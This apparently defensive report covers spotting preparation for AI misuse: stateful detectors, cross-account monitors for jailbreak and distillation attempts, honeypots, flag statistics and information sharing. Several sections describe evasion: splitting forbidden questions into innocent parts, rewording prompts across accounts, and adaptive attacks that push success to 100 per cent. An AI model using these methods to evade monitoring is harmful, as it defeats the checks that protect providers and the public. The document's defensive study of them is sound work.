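The real detector used 256 numbers for each picture and the 50 nearest neighbours. The researchers set the threshold so that 0.1 per cent of ordinary pictures would raise an alarm.

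### The first detectors

PRADA, which came a year earlier, looks for attempts to copy a model by examining the distances between one customer's successive requests. These distances roughly followed a bell curve for ordinary customers, but not for the artificial inputs that attackers used to copy models. Juuti and colleagues reported that PRADA detected every copying attack known at the time, with no false positives. *D-ADD* (2025) found PRADA unsuitable for several later copying methods.

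Chen and colleagues tried two existing attacks on their detector. One needed an average of about 14,720 requests to produce an adversarial picture and set off 288 alarms. The other needed about 325,200 requests and set off 6,377. Both attacks set off one alarm for every 51 requests, because the detector cleared the customer's history after each alarm and then had to collect 50 more requests.

Both attacks still succeeded. The researchers expected the provider to close an account after each alarm, so that an attacker would need hundreds or thousands of accounts. That requirement is a weaker deterrent now, because the first Alibaba pool that Anthropic described had nearly 5,000 accounts, more than enough for the quicker attack.

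Blacklight compares requests from all customers and rejects suspicious ones without having to ban anyone, so it depends less on the cost of accounts. It rounds off a picture's pixel values, divides them into overlapping segments and hashes each segment together with a secret value. It keeps 50 hashes per picture and treats two pictures as part of an attack if they share enough hashes.

In tests, Blacklight detected all five kinds of attack, usually within two to six requests for four of them. No attack succeeded when Blacklight rejected the requests it detected. Persistent attackers succeeded 78 to 100 per cent of the time against the detector from 2019.

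Attackers who adapt to a detector can lower its detection rate, as Chen and colleagues found when they attacked their own. The owner can compensate by flagging requests that are less similar to each other, but will then flag honest customers more often. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) analyses this trade-off mathematically and derives upper limits on the detection rate.

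### Why text is harder to compare

Two versions of a picture have similar pixels, but an attacker can ask a language model for the same thing in completely different words. Honest people also often send similar requests, for example when a whole school has to summarise the same novel. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* that a detector for text has to compare meanings, and then judge whether a group of similar requests is harmful.

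*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) introduced a test for detectors in which the attacker splits a forbidden question into harmless-looking parts. Detectors that read one prompt at a time had trouble noticing the attack, while those that kept a history showed promise.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that analyzes requests across accounts fast enough to use on live traffic (*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*). An ordinary classifier scores how suspicious each request is, and the monitor groups requests with similar meanings. When a group contains enough suspicious requests from different sessions, a language model reads them together and decides whether they belong to one attack.

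The researchers mixed attacks on computer systems with ordinary traffic. With 100 ordinary conversations for every malicious one, their monitor caught 65.8 per cent of attacks and refused something in 1.47 per cent of ordinary conversations. A standard monitor, which judges each conversation separately, caught 55 per cent at the same refusal rate. With ten ordinary conversations for every malicious one, the new monitor caught 81 to 87 per cent and the standard one 75 per cent. The new monitor's advantage therefore shrinks as ordinary traffic grows, and a large provider probably has far more than 100 ordinary conversations for each malicious one.

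Brown's team designed the monitor to detect attacks split among accounts, but it also caught test runs. Six testers spent two months trying to defeat it. Those who used jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, tended to try variants of the same prompt across sessions, even after switching accounts. The monitor flagged their requests more often as the variants accumulated.

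Sabolić and colleagues tested a monitor of the same design against programs that automate test runs. The programs rewrote a prompt thousands of times, and their only feedback was whether the defence had blocked each attempt. When a classifier judged each request separately, one program got past it for 77 per cent of 35 harmful requests, and another for 80 per cent. The monitor cut these figures to 0 and 9 per cent. Once it had blocked a group of requests, it also blocked later variants in that group, so the feedback no longer showed which changes helped.

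Those runs contained no ordinary traffic, so the monitor might do worse on a busy service. When the researchers adapted their attacks to the monitor, success rates rose to as much as 100 per cent. However, the monitor used only the text of the requests. A provider could also check payment details, network addresses and other links between accounts, which stay the same when an attacker rewords a prompt.

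### A test of twelve thousand requests

Anthropic reports that an unnamed laboratory rehearsed an attack on Claude. Anthropic tries to keep Claude's full reasoning from customers to hinder distillation. The laboratory sent over 12,000 requests, each testing a different technique for extracting that reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the laboratory then used the successful techniques in a larger distillation campaign.

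A provider can look for two differences between a test like this and normal use. Customers who want useful answers tend to keep using prompts that work, but here the sender changed the method with every request while keeping the same aim. The number of rejections also stands out. If a provider normally rejects one request in 1,000, it would expect about 12 rejections in 12,000 requests, but if nine-tenths of the test requests failed, there would be 10,800. The sender could hide this by using many accounts, so the provider should count rejections across linked accounts as well as within each one.

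A search for near-identical wording might miss much of the test, since the laboratory deliberately varied its technique. Grouping requests by what they try to obtain would probably work better. Anthropic says it has built classifiers to detect extraction attempts.

Safety researchers run similar tests. To measure how well a model resists manipulation, they may send thousands of different attempts, most of which fail, and record the ones that work. The provider can ask researchers to register beforehand. Otherwise, the clearest difference may be that a researcher normally reports a technique that works, while an attacker uses it in bulk. A provider that waits to see which happens loses its early warning of an attack.

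A provider that notices the test before the main campaign can ban the accounts and use its record of the requests that worked to fix the weaknesses they exploited. Anthropic doesn't say whether it noticed this test at the time or found it while investigating the campaign, so the case is not evidence of early detection.

Attackers can also switch targets after a failed test. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to extract cybersecurity skills from the Fable model but gave up because the safeguards degraded the results. Its staff then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards they considered weaker. The first company to see a test may therefore be able to warn the next target.

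### Decoys that imitate AI services

Many organisations run open-weight models on their own servers, and some leave those servers open to the internet. No model provider sees the requests, so researchers set up honeypots to find out who is testing such servers and what they try.

*OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes four decoys that imitated servers running Ollama, a popular program for hosting open-weight models. Between 29 June and 20 September 2026, the decoys recorded 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses. One address sent 63,690 of the requests, so the number of addresses is a better guide to the number of visitors. About 79 per cent of the requests were only for information about the server and its models.

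Zenity Labs' *Scanning for AI* reports that between February and June its decoys received tens of thousands of requests that did not attack them. The senders were checking whether a model was running, which model it was and what else the server offered. When they did send the model a prompt, it was usually trivial, such as a request to multiply 7 by 8. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, advises owners in *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* to watch for simple test questions and for rapid requests to many models. According to SecurityWeek, GreyNoise thinks the likely aim is to identify the model without setting off an alarm. But, as with tests of stolen keys, the owner's own monitoring program may send similar requests.

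A visit alone is weak evidence of an attack. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) describes a small web server that scanners searched for language models and AI assistants' configuration files, even though it ran no AI services. Some scanners belong to researchers. eSecurity Planet's *AI Deployments Targeted in 91,000+ Attack Sessions* reports that GreyNoise thought one campaign against its decoys might be the work of bug bounty hunters.

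Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) divide visitors into five classes in *InferD* and expect the more sophisticated classes to be rarer. The last column shows what a defender could reasonably infer.

| Visitor | What it does | What the defender learns |
|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate scanner | Sends the same few requests to every server | Outsiders can reach the server |
| Fingerprinter | Lists models and software versions | Someone may be compiling a list of targets |
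| Credential abuser | Tries API keys | Someone wants access; a planted key also shows where they got it |
| Exploit operator | Sends an attack on a particular flaw | A real server with that flaw would be in danger |
| Agentic actor | Works through several steps and uses tools | What the visitor is trying to achieve |

### Scanning or targeted interest?

Automated scanners can easily contact only one decoy or keep returning to it, so neither pattern shows that a visitor chose the decoy deliberately. Elzer and colleagues found that 65 per cent of addresses contacted only one of their four decoys, none of which belonged to a real target. In about two-thirds of cases, an address that visited a decoy contacted it again.

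A visitor's actions after identifying the server are better evidence of hostility. Requests for a decoy to download a model came from only 45 of the 2,793 addresses. Some visitors tried to read stored cloud credentials, and others tried to install cryptocurrency-mining software. A visitor's history can also indicate hostility. SecurityWeek reports on two addresses that opened 80,469 sessions with GreyNoise's decoys in 11 days, probing more than 70 model endpoints. Both also had links to attacks on more than 200 known vulnerabilities.

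Even a hostile visitor may be attacking every open server it finds. A decoy can show interest in one organisation only if it is connected with that organisation. For example, the organisation's private code could contain a honeytoken that appears to open an account on the decoy. Anyone who uses the honeytoken has probably read the code. The organisation can also put a decoy beside its real AI server and check whether addresses that probe the decoy have contacted the real one.

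Focused Hunts' *Last Week in Threats* (2026) gives more recent figures from the AI Honeypot Observatory. In the week of 2 to 8 November, 2,196 addresses contacted the observatory's decoys, and it classed 721 of them, about a third, as mass scanners. The rest did not necessarily single out a target, since an address can try stolen keys on many servers without being a mass scanner.

The decoy must not become useful to attackers. Hammouchi and Lenzini's decoy has no model behind it. It gives prepared answers, records what the visitor tried to do and cannot open outgoing connections. In an early deployment, it received a program for stealing cloud credentials from three sources and recorded the program without running it.

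A visitor can discover that a simple decoy has no model behind it by asking a question with a checkable answer. Hammouchi and Lenzini expect only a small minority of visitors to test whether the model can reason. But more than half of the prompts that Elzer and colleagues received were arithmetic questions, so even a simple decoy may need to answer arithmetic correctly. Their more elaborate decoys calculate the answers.

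### Telling AI agents from scripts

An AI agent can read an unexpected reply and change its plan, while an ordinary script sends a fixed series of requests or chooses among responses its author planned. A decoy can test for this by mentioning, say, that the customer files have moved to an oddly named folder. If the visitor opens that folder next, it has probably understood the message. A person could do the same but would usually take longer to read the message and type a command, so the defender should also check how quickly the visitor acts.

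A single request reveals little about an agent, as Hammouchi and Lenzini point out, so the decoy has to follow the whole session. Elzer and colleagues treated requests from the same address and client software as one session until 30 minutes passed without a request. An agent that changes its address would appear as several visitors, each of which might look like a simple script.

Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* presents visitors with a service that appears vulnerable and uses techniques meant to identify AI agents among them. It has logged about 16.6 million interactions, but that total covers all visitors and doesn't show how many interactions came from agents.

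Requests that mention tools are easy to misread. Some visitors to the Ollama decoys offered the model tools for reading and writing files. Elzer and colleagues think these visitors were trying to use the model to run an agent, but they could still have been ordinary scripts, which can send such requests as easily as agents can.

People use agents for research and authorised security tests as well as attacks, so identifying an agent doesn't establish that its owner is an attacker. The agent's actions are more informative. If an agent finds a planted cloud credential and tries to log in with it, the defender has much better evidence of an attack than if the agent only lists the available models.

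## Deciding when a signal justifies action

Hardly anyone has an innocent reason to use a honeytoken, but most other signs of preparation, such as a newly enabled AI service or a long session about vulnerabilities, are far more often harmless than part of an attack.

Before an attack, defenders have no stolen files or strange logins to investigate, and someone preparing one may still fail, run out of money or change their mind. Defenders therefore have to decide how much to inconvenience a person who hasn't harmed anyone and probably won't. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution compares the search for illicit distillation among legitimate requests to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack" (quoted in Michigan Public, 2026).

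### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose that a model provider has 10 million accounts and that attackers control 1,000 of them. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The provider builds a detector that catches 99 per cent of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags only 0.5 per cent of the honest ones:

1,000 × 99 per cent = 990 correct flags

9,999,000 × 0.5 per cent ≈ 50,000 false alarms

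990 ÷ (990 + 50,000) ≈ 2 per cent

About 98 of every 100 flagged accounts belong to honest customers, even though the detector classifies more than 99 per cent of all accounts correctly. This happens because the base rate, the share of accounts that are malicious, is only one in 10,000. With so few attackers, wrongly flagging a tiny fraction of honest customers produces many more flags than the attackers do.

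The same detector's flags are much more likely to be correct where attackers are more common. If the provider runs it only on 10,000 new accounts that share a feature with a banned network, and one in 100 of those accounts is malicious, the detector correctly flags 99 accounts and wrongly flags about 50. About two-thirds of the flags are correct, but the provider learns nothing about attackers outside that group.

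The provider can also wait for a second signal before acting. Suppose that this signal appears in 80 per cent of the malicious accounts that the detector flagged and in 1 per cent of the honest ones:

990 × 80 per cent = 792 attackers

50,000 × 1 per cent = 500 honest customers

792 ÷ (792 + 500) ≈ 61 per cent

The improvement is large, but 208 attackers now escape instead of 10. With a third signal as good as the second, 99 per cent of the flags would be right, but 366 attackers would escape.

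### When two signals are really one

That calculation works only if the signals are independent, meaning that an honest customer who sets off the first is no more likely than other honest customers to set off the second. Suppose instead that the detector looks for network addresses that fraudsters have used, and that the second signal is a login from two countries on the same day. Only 1 per cent of honest customers might log in that way, but a VPN can cause both signals. If most of the 50,000 false alarms come from VPN users, perhaps 40 per cent of them will also show the second signal:

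50,000 × 40 per cent = 20,000 honest customers

792 ÷ (792 + 20,000) ≈ 4 per cent

An analyst who assumed independence would report that 61 per cent of these flags were right. The same mistaken assumption made the classroom of students look like fraudsters.

Before it bans anyone, the provider can check whether legitimate accounts that show one signal often show the other too. It expected about 1,300 accounts to show both signals and found nearly 21,000, so either there are far more attackers than it thought or the signals overlap in this way. Reviewing a few hundred of the accounts will usually show which explanation is right. A second signal from a different kind of record, such as a bank's report that the payment card was stolen, is less likely to overlap with the first, because using a VPN doesn't cause card theft.

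### What a weak flag can justify

A flag that is right 2 per cent of the time can still justify a cheap response. Suppose that banning an honest customer does $500 of harm and that a completed attack does $10,000. Suppose too that only one in ten of the attackers the provider catches at this stage would have completed an attack, so banning one prevents $1,000 of harm on average. For every 100 accounts that set off only the first detector, a ban would prevent much less harm than it caused:

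2 × $1,000 = $2,000 prevented

98 × $500 = $49,000 caused

An identity check might cost an honest customer $5 worth of time and stop half of the attackers:

2 × $500 = $1,000 prevented

98 × $5 = $490 caused

With these figures, a ban is worthwhile when at least a third of the flagged accounts are malicious. If every flagged attacker were certain to complete the attack, that threshold would fall to about 5 per cent. The same evidence can therefore justify a ban during an attack but not during preparation.

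Two independent signals would pass the test, because 61 per cent of the customers banned would be attackers. The provider would still ban 500 honest customers to stop 792 attackers, and the dollar figures don't measure whether that is fair to the 500. The method also fails when the possible harm is enormous, because almost any flag would then justify a ban. In biology, where a mistake could be catastrophic, Anthropic concluded that it can't reliably work out a user's intent in highly technical work with both good and bad uses. It now thinks the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users, which check people before they get access.

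### Choosing a response

Defenders can respond in several ways besides a ban. Each response reveals different information to the attacker, and one that reveals too much can make the others ineffective.

| Response | Main reason to choose it | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | The evidence is weak, nobody is in immediate danger and more accounts may come to light | Nothing, if the service behaves as before |
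| Add friction, such as an identity check | Many flags are wrong, and most honest customers can pass | Something about the account looked suspicious |
| Restrict what the account can do | One capability is dangerous and the rest of the use looks ordinary | Roughly which activity caused the restriction |
| Ban | The evidence is strong or serious harm is close | Which accounts the provider has found and, from the survivors, which it hasn't |
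| Warn the likely target | The target can fix a flaw or change its passwords | Nothing until the target's defences change |
| Share privately | The attacker probably uses other companies' services too | Nothing, unless a recipient acts or leaks |
| Publish | There are too many possible victims to contact one by one | Every trace in the publication, and often how the defender found it |
| Seek a takedown | A server or file is dangerous and its host will cooperate | The resource is gone, and perhaps who complained, because some hosts forward complaints to the customer |

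If a short delay is acceptable, a defender should usually start with the responses the attacker is least likely to notice. It can warn the target and tell other companies, then have the accounts and servers shut down at the same time, and publish last. If it publishes first, the attacker can move everything before the hosting companies act.

Defenders can also publish some evidence and share some privately. After investigating the Chinese studio that ran thousands of invented dating profiles, Anthropic published domains and other infrastructure that it thought the studio controlled. It privately told Apple and Google how the apps got past store review. Apple and Google needed those details, and publishing them would have taught other developers to do the same.

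Stolen credentials call for a different response, because banning the account would punish the victim. When the freight group used a software firm's stolen API key to write a password stealer, the provider could have blocked the requests and told the firm to replace its key. It couldn't have warned the freight company, because a general-purpose password stealer contains nothing that identifies its target. The agent skill that appeared a week later mentioned customs forms, which would have suggested an industry to warn.

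### How sure the defender must be about who did it

A provider can ban a network of accounts without knowing its operator's name. It only has to show that the accounts belong together and broke the rules. It needs much better evidence to publicly name a company or accuse a government.

Readers can easily miss the words investigators use to show how strong their evidence is. Anthropic attributes the distillation campaigns to particular laboratories "with high confidence". It is more cautious about the espionage group GTG-20006, calling the attribution "consistent with" public reporting about Midnight Blizzard, which leaves open the possibility that another group with similar habits was responsible. It describes other attackers as "suspected" affiliates of ShinyHunters. Saying that Anthropic "identified" the attackers in all three cases would overstate the last two attributions.

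Probability also differs from confidence. US intelligence agencies use "likely" for a probability of 55 to 80 per cent and "almost certainly" for 95 per cent or more, and they rate their confidence separately, according to the quality of the sources and reasoning. An analyst can therefore have high confidence that something is only likely. Confidence also applies to a specific claim. Google had high confidence that criminals had used AI to develop the zero-day exploit it found in 2026, but readers can't infer from this how sure it was of the criminals' identities.

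Governments can impose much heavier penalties than a ban, so they need to be more certain who was responsible. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill that a House committee advanced in April 2026. It would give the US government 180 days to determine which foreign organisations had carried out extraction attacks on American models. Those organisations could then face export restrictions and frozen assets. Just Security points out that the public debate has so far depended on disclosures by the companies whose models were targeted. A government assessment could provide a second source, but only if officials collected their own evidence.

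### Appeals

Some bans will be wrong, so the provider needs a way to reverse them. If it bans all 1,292 accounts that showed both signals, 500 honest customers lose access. Suppose 300 appeal and the reviewers restore all their accounts. The other 200 stay banned, and the provider may never hear from them. Some will have assumed an appeal was pointless or opened an account with a competitor.

An honest customer can answer an accusation only if the provider explains it, but an attacker could use a full explanation to learn what to change. A reasonable compromise is to name the rule and the general problem, such as suspected resale, without revealing the exact signal. Someone who didn't make the original decision should review the customer's response. That reviewer should be able to restore access while the customer looks for documents, because a business that depends on a model can lose more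 during a week's wait than from the eventual decision.

Reviewers also have to expect convincing appeals from attackers. For example, the attacker who robbed two companies and claimed bug bounties from them could have submitted real payment records as proof of honest security work.

European data-protection law gives people a right to human review of some fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. A freelance programmer who lost access to their main work tool would have a stronger claim to review than someone who lost a chatbot they used for recipes, who would struggle to show a serious effect.

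### How much of a customer's work to read

Investigators can often resolve a doubtful flag by reading what the customer wrote. But reading everything behind the first detector's 51,000 flags would expose the private work of about 50,000 honest people. It is less intrusive to check payment details and links to other accounts first, and open the conversations only if serious suspicion remains. The provider can also record which employee opened which conversation and why, so that someone can check for misuse of this access.

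A broad search mostly finds innocent work, even when it starts from a plausible suspicion. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have had military uses. Anthropic argues that such findings could give governments early warning of dangerous research. That warning is a real benefit, but providing it means that a private company looks through scientists' unpublished work and decides what officials should know.

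An investigation can also uncover data from people who never signed up with the provider. Moonshot secretly relayed its customers' requests to Claude, so Anthropic found those customers' data when it investigated Moonshot. One customer, an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company, had sent requests containing internal code and working credentials from several firms.

Some business customers have contracts under which the provider keeps no record of their prompts or answers. A hospital or law firm may have good reasons to insist on this. But investigators can't review conversations that weren't stored, and Anthropic lists abuse of these arrangements among the ways that state-linked researchers evade its controls. A provider could offer such contracts only to organisations whose identity it has checked, which would protect their confidentiality without giving unverified customers the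 same cover.

### Do attackers simply move elsewhere?

An objection to nearly every response is that the attacker will replace what was lost and carry on, and there is good evidence for this. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first account pool, the traffic quickly moved to a second. After ARTEX's developer took it off GitHub, researchers counted thousands of new consoles. The developer also said there would be no more updates, but people still had their existing copies. Cox reports that the FBI issued a warning about ARTEX in November, by which time attackers had used it against targets in government, healthcare, defence and several other sectors.

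How much a ban achieves depends on how fast the attacker can recover and how soon the provider finds the replacements. If a network works for 30 days before each ban and then needs three days to rebuild, it loses 9 per cent of its working time:

3 ÷ (30 + 3) ≈ 9 per cent

If the provider finds each new network after five days, the loss rises to 38 per cent:

3 ÷ (5 + 3) ≈ 38 per cent

An operator with spare accounts ready can recover almost at once, as Alibaba did, and so loses little time either way. But the switch can help investigators, because the timing connects the two sets of accounts if one stops and the other immediately takes up the same work.

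Early action achieves more when it removes something the attacker can't easily replace. The criminals with the AI-developed zero-day could use it against many targets, and one patch could close the flaw for all of them. Sandra Joyce, who heads Google's threat intelligence work, told a congressional subcommittee in June that Google and the software's maker had disclosed and patched the flaw before mass exploitation could occur (Joyce, 2026, *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*). She was more definite than Google Threat Intelligence Group had been in May. Her testimony doesn't rule out that the criminals had tried the exploit on a few victims first, and a patch protects only the people who install it.

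Google closed the accounts of an espionage group that was using Gemini to design an automated attack system. This is a weaker example because the group still had its ideas and could have continued with another company's model, or with an open-weight model that no provider could monitor.

### Who shares findings with whom

When attackers move to another company, that company has to investigate from scratch unless the first one shares what it knows. Large American AI developers share such information mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* says that the members agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Its *Progress Update* of February 2026 says that they have since exchanged security vulnerabilities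 and collections of jailbreaks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that three of the members were also using the Forum to detect distillation.

The agreement defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorised access to advanced models or to manipulate them. A network of fraudulent accounts fits that definition. It is less clear that it covers a person who uses a model under their own name to write malware to attack someone else, though the Forum lists "cyber-threat indicators" among the information members may share.

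The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* says that recipients may use shared information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving threat detection. It also argues that early-warning signals belong in voluntary channels, because companies would share fewer suspicions if doing so could trigger a legal duty to report them. The Forum's members have an interest in this argument, since they would have to comply with any mandatory reporting rules. The argument is still strong for signs of preparation, because a regulator that required reports of every flag would receive mostly false alarms. However, a voluntary system lets a company withhold embarrassing information.

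The US government has been adding channels of its own. In an April memorandum, the White House science office promised to tell American AI companies about foreign distillation campaigns, including the methods and organisations involved. In February, Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) described plans for a centre where companies and agencies could exchange reports of attacks and vulnerabilities involving AI. In July, the administration unveiled Gold Eagle, a Treasury-managed clearinghouse for AI-related cyber threats. CyberScoop reported that the clearinghouse was already receiving information about vulnerabilities and deciding which to patch first. This work would help with a flaw like the criminals' zero-day, but much less with a suspicious account or a server that attackers are still setting up.

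Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, would rather see officials improve the existing channels. In his testimony to Congress, *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), he noted that many developers already share information voluntarily with the government, and asked for "signal rather than volume". With so many channels, a company that finds an attack in preparation may lose time working out whom to call.

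### Legal and competitive obstacles

Antitrust law makes companies nervous about sharing information because it restricts what competitors may agree on. Two AI companies that exchange the network addresses of a fraud ring are protecting their customers, but they could be breaking the law if they also discussed prices or agreed on which customers to refuse. The International Center for Law & Economics notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google remained unsure what they could lawfully exchange even after they began working together on distillation.

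Just Security argues that a narrow exchange of security information would probably survive a legal challenge, but only after a court had weighed the particular facts, so cautious company lawyers slow it down. It adds that asking the antitrust agencies (the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission) for an opinion first can take months, which is too slow when an attacker's console stays online for eight days. The agencies could instead reassure all companies at once with a public statement. In 2014 they declared that antitrust law should not be a "roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing", and Just Security wants a similar statement for AI. The agencies have asked for public comments on new guidance about collaboration between competitors, including information sharing.

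A separate dispute may have made the lawyers more cautious. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports a September lawsuit that accuses the four companies of conspiring to slow AI development. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies have also asked for a broad antitrust exemption so that they could coordinate a slowdown, a request the administration called "moat-digging". Neither the lawsuit nor the request concerns threat sharing, but both make it politically harder to ask for an exemption for exchanging attackers' addresses, even though that exemption could be far narrower.

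The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives American companies some legal protection, including from antitrust claims, when they share indicators of cyber threats with each other or the government. It requires them to remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat. The law expired in autumn 2025, and Congress has since renewed it for short periods, with some gaps. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that it will expire again on 11 December 2026. The House version of the annual defence bill would extend it for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants any long renewal to include limits on government pressure over online speech.

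The uncertainty seems to have done limited damage so far. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, whose Cyber Threat Alliance helps companies exchange findings, says he has not seen "too much change" among companies that already share. He thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting. He also thinks the law's definitions could cover much of what AI companies need, but that Congress should add distillation attacks explicitly.

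Competition creates problems that legal protection wouldn't remove. A company that describes a fraud ring to its rivals may reveal how its detection works, how many customers it has lost to fraud, or that its safeguards failed. Smaller companies may not hear about the ring. SpaceXAI and the start-ups are outside the Forum, so an attacker all six members have banned can look for a provider that never received the warning. The Forum said in February that it planned to try sharing with other developers.

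A company that receives a warning should look for its own evidence before acting on it. Suppose one provider bans a customer because of a weak flag and passes on the customer's email address. A second provider closes that person's account because of the tip, and the first takes the second ban as confirmation. Both have acted on the same evidence, which was probably wrong, so an honest customer has probably lost access to two services. To help the recipient check, each warning should state what the sender saw and how often such evidence turns out to be right.

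## Measuring whether early detection works

A company can report how often its warnings are right only if it has checked them. Most published accounts of early detection describe successes. A provider that catches one group of attackers a month may be catching nearly all of them or hardly any, and it has to estimate how many it missed to find out.

### Recall, precision and lead time

Recall is the share of real attack preparations that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The detector that searched 10 million invented accounts for 1,000 attackers had 99 per cent recall but 2 per cent precision, so a provider that published only one of those figures would have badly misled readers.

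Precision is the easier of the two to measure. Investigators take a random sample of flags and examine each one to decide whether it was right. If 4 of 200 flags correctly identify attackers, precision is about 2 per cent. Investigators should report undecided cases separately rather than omit them without saying so, because leaving them out can change the result a great deal.

Lead time is the time between when a defender detects preparation and when the attacker first uses, or would have used, that preparation to cause harm. A defender who had spotted the freight group's malicious skill on the day it was uploaded would have had two weeks of lead time. If a defender notices the preparation only after the attack has begun, the lead time is negative.

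Average lead times are hard to interpret because a defender who stops an attack never learns when it would have happened. Leaving out those cases removes the defender's best results from the average, but including them means guessing a date. It is safer to report how many preparations the defender found before any harmful use, and how many afterwards. These counts can still overstate the benefit of early detection, because some of the attackers who were stopped early would have given up anyway.

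### What a coverage table leaves out

Security teams often report coverage, the share of techniques in a catalogue that they have some way to detect. ATLAS has sixteen top-level techniques under Resource Development and AI Attack Staging. A provider with at least one detection rule for each of twelve of them could claim 75 per cent coverage, even if each rule caught only one attacker in a hundred.

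The table also gives every technique the same weight. Suppose 70 of 100 attackers build their own tools and 10 publish poisoned datasets. A rule that catches half of the toolmakers finds 35 attackers, while a rule that catches all of the dataset poisoners finds 10, but each rule fills one cell in the table.

Real attackers' use of AI is at least as uneven. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and sorted 13,873 observations of their users' actions into ATT&CK's techniques. Develop Capabilities, which includes writing malware, appeared in 574 of the accounts, while only 54 used AI for lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others inside a network). The study did not use ATLAS, but the same problem applies to it.

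The number of techniques an attacker uses is also a poor guide to how dangerous the attacker is. The Chinese state-sponsored group that had posed as security auditors (Anthropic calls it GTG-1002) received the study's maximum risk score of 100. It used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16, but several accounts rated low-risk used more than 30. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) also reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

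Guru and colleagues think GTG-1002 stood out because its AI agents linked the techniques into a whole operation and decided what to do next. ATT&CK had no entry for this behaviour, so a defender could have covered every technique in the table and still had no rule for it. MITRE has added AI-enabled techniques to ATT&CK since the study, which may have narrowed this gap. The risk score is Anthropic's own and partly measures how much harm an attacker did or could have done, so other analysts might rank the accounts differently.

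A coverage table is much more useful to an analyst if each cell contains a test result, such as "found 18 of 20 test cases, half of them within a day", instead of a tick.

### Planting test cases

A defender can measure detection with a seeded test, which means planting harmless imitations of attack preparation and counting how many the detection team finds. A model provider's staff might open several accounts that behave like an attacker's small account pool. A package registry might upload a package that contacts the tester's server during installation but takes nothing from the computer. Someone testing an internet scanning service can put a well-known attack console on a rented server with no targets.

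Suppose that the team finds 18 of 20 planted cases. The measured recall is 90 per cent, but with so few tests it could easily have been higher or lower by chance. The Wilson method, a standard way of calculating the uncertainty in a small sample, gives a 95 per cent interval:

(0.90 + 0.096 ± 0.163) ÷ 1.192 ≈ 0.70 to 0.97

The 0.163 is the margin for chance, and the 0.096 and 1.192 are corrections for the small sample. The true recall could plausibly be from 70 to 97 per cent. Even if all 20 were found, the lower limit would be about 84 per cent. If 180 of 200 were found, the interval would narrow to 85 to 93 per cent.

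The interval accounts only for random variation in which test cases were sampled. If the testers imitated careless attackers and the real ones are careful, the result will be too high however many tests they run. For example, the team might have found all ten careless test cases and eight of the ten careful ones. The 90 per cent would then apply to an even mix of the two, and a provider whose attackers are mostly careful should expect a rate closer to 80 per cent. Testers also tend to imitate attacks that somebody has already caught, since those are the ones they know about.

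The detection team must not know which cases are tests. If all 20 test accounts come from the company's own office network, the team may learn to recognise its colleagues instead of attackers. But someone in charge should have the full list of tests, so that nobody reports a test server to its hosting provider or publishes its address.

Seeded tests can also measure lead time, because the testers know when each preparation began and can decide in advance when the simulated attack would start. If the team found 18 of the 20 cases, but six of them after that date, it found only 12 (60 per cent) in time. For a potential victim, that figure matters more than the overall detection rate of 90 per cent.

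### Estimating what two searches both missed

Seeded tests measure how good a detector is, but not how many real attackers there are. Capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count fish, can give an estimate if two people search for the same thing separately. Suppose that one scan of the internet finds 800 attack servers, another finds 600, and 400 appear in both. The second scan found half of the servers that the first had found. If it also found half of all the servers, its 600 must be half of the total:

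800 × 600 ÷ 400 = 1,200

Together the scans found 1,000 different servers (800 + 600 − 400), so the estimate of 1,200 implies that both scans missed about 200. Chance alone would move that estimate by only about 50 either way, but the error can be much larger if the assumptions behind it are wrong.

The calculation assumes that a server found in one scan is no more or less likely to appear in the other. This is often false because two scanners tend to cover the same places. Suppose another 600 servers have their consoles behind a firewall, where neither scan can detect them. The real total is then 1,800, but the estimate is still 1,200 because the two lists and their overlap are unchanged.

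The estimate is also too low if some servers are merely harder to find. Imagine 1,000 careless operators whose servers each scan finds 70 per cent of the time, and 1,000 careful ones whose servers it finds 10 per cent of the time. Each scan finds 800 servers and about 500 appear in both, which gives:

800 × 800 ÷ 500 = 1,280

The true number is 2,000. Most of the missing servers belong to the careful operators, who may well be the more dangerous ones.

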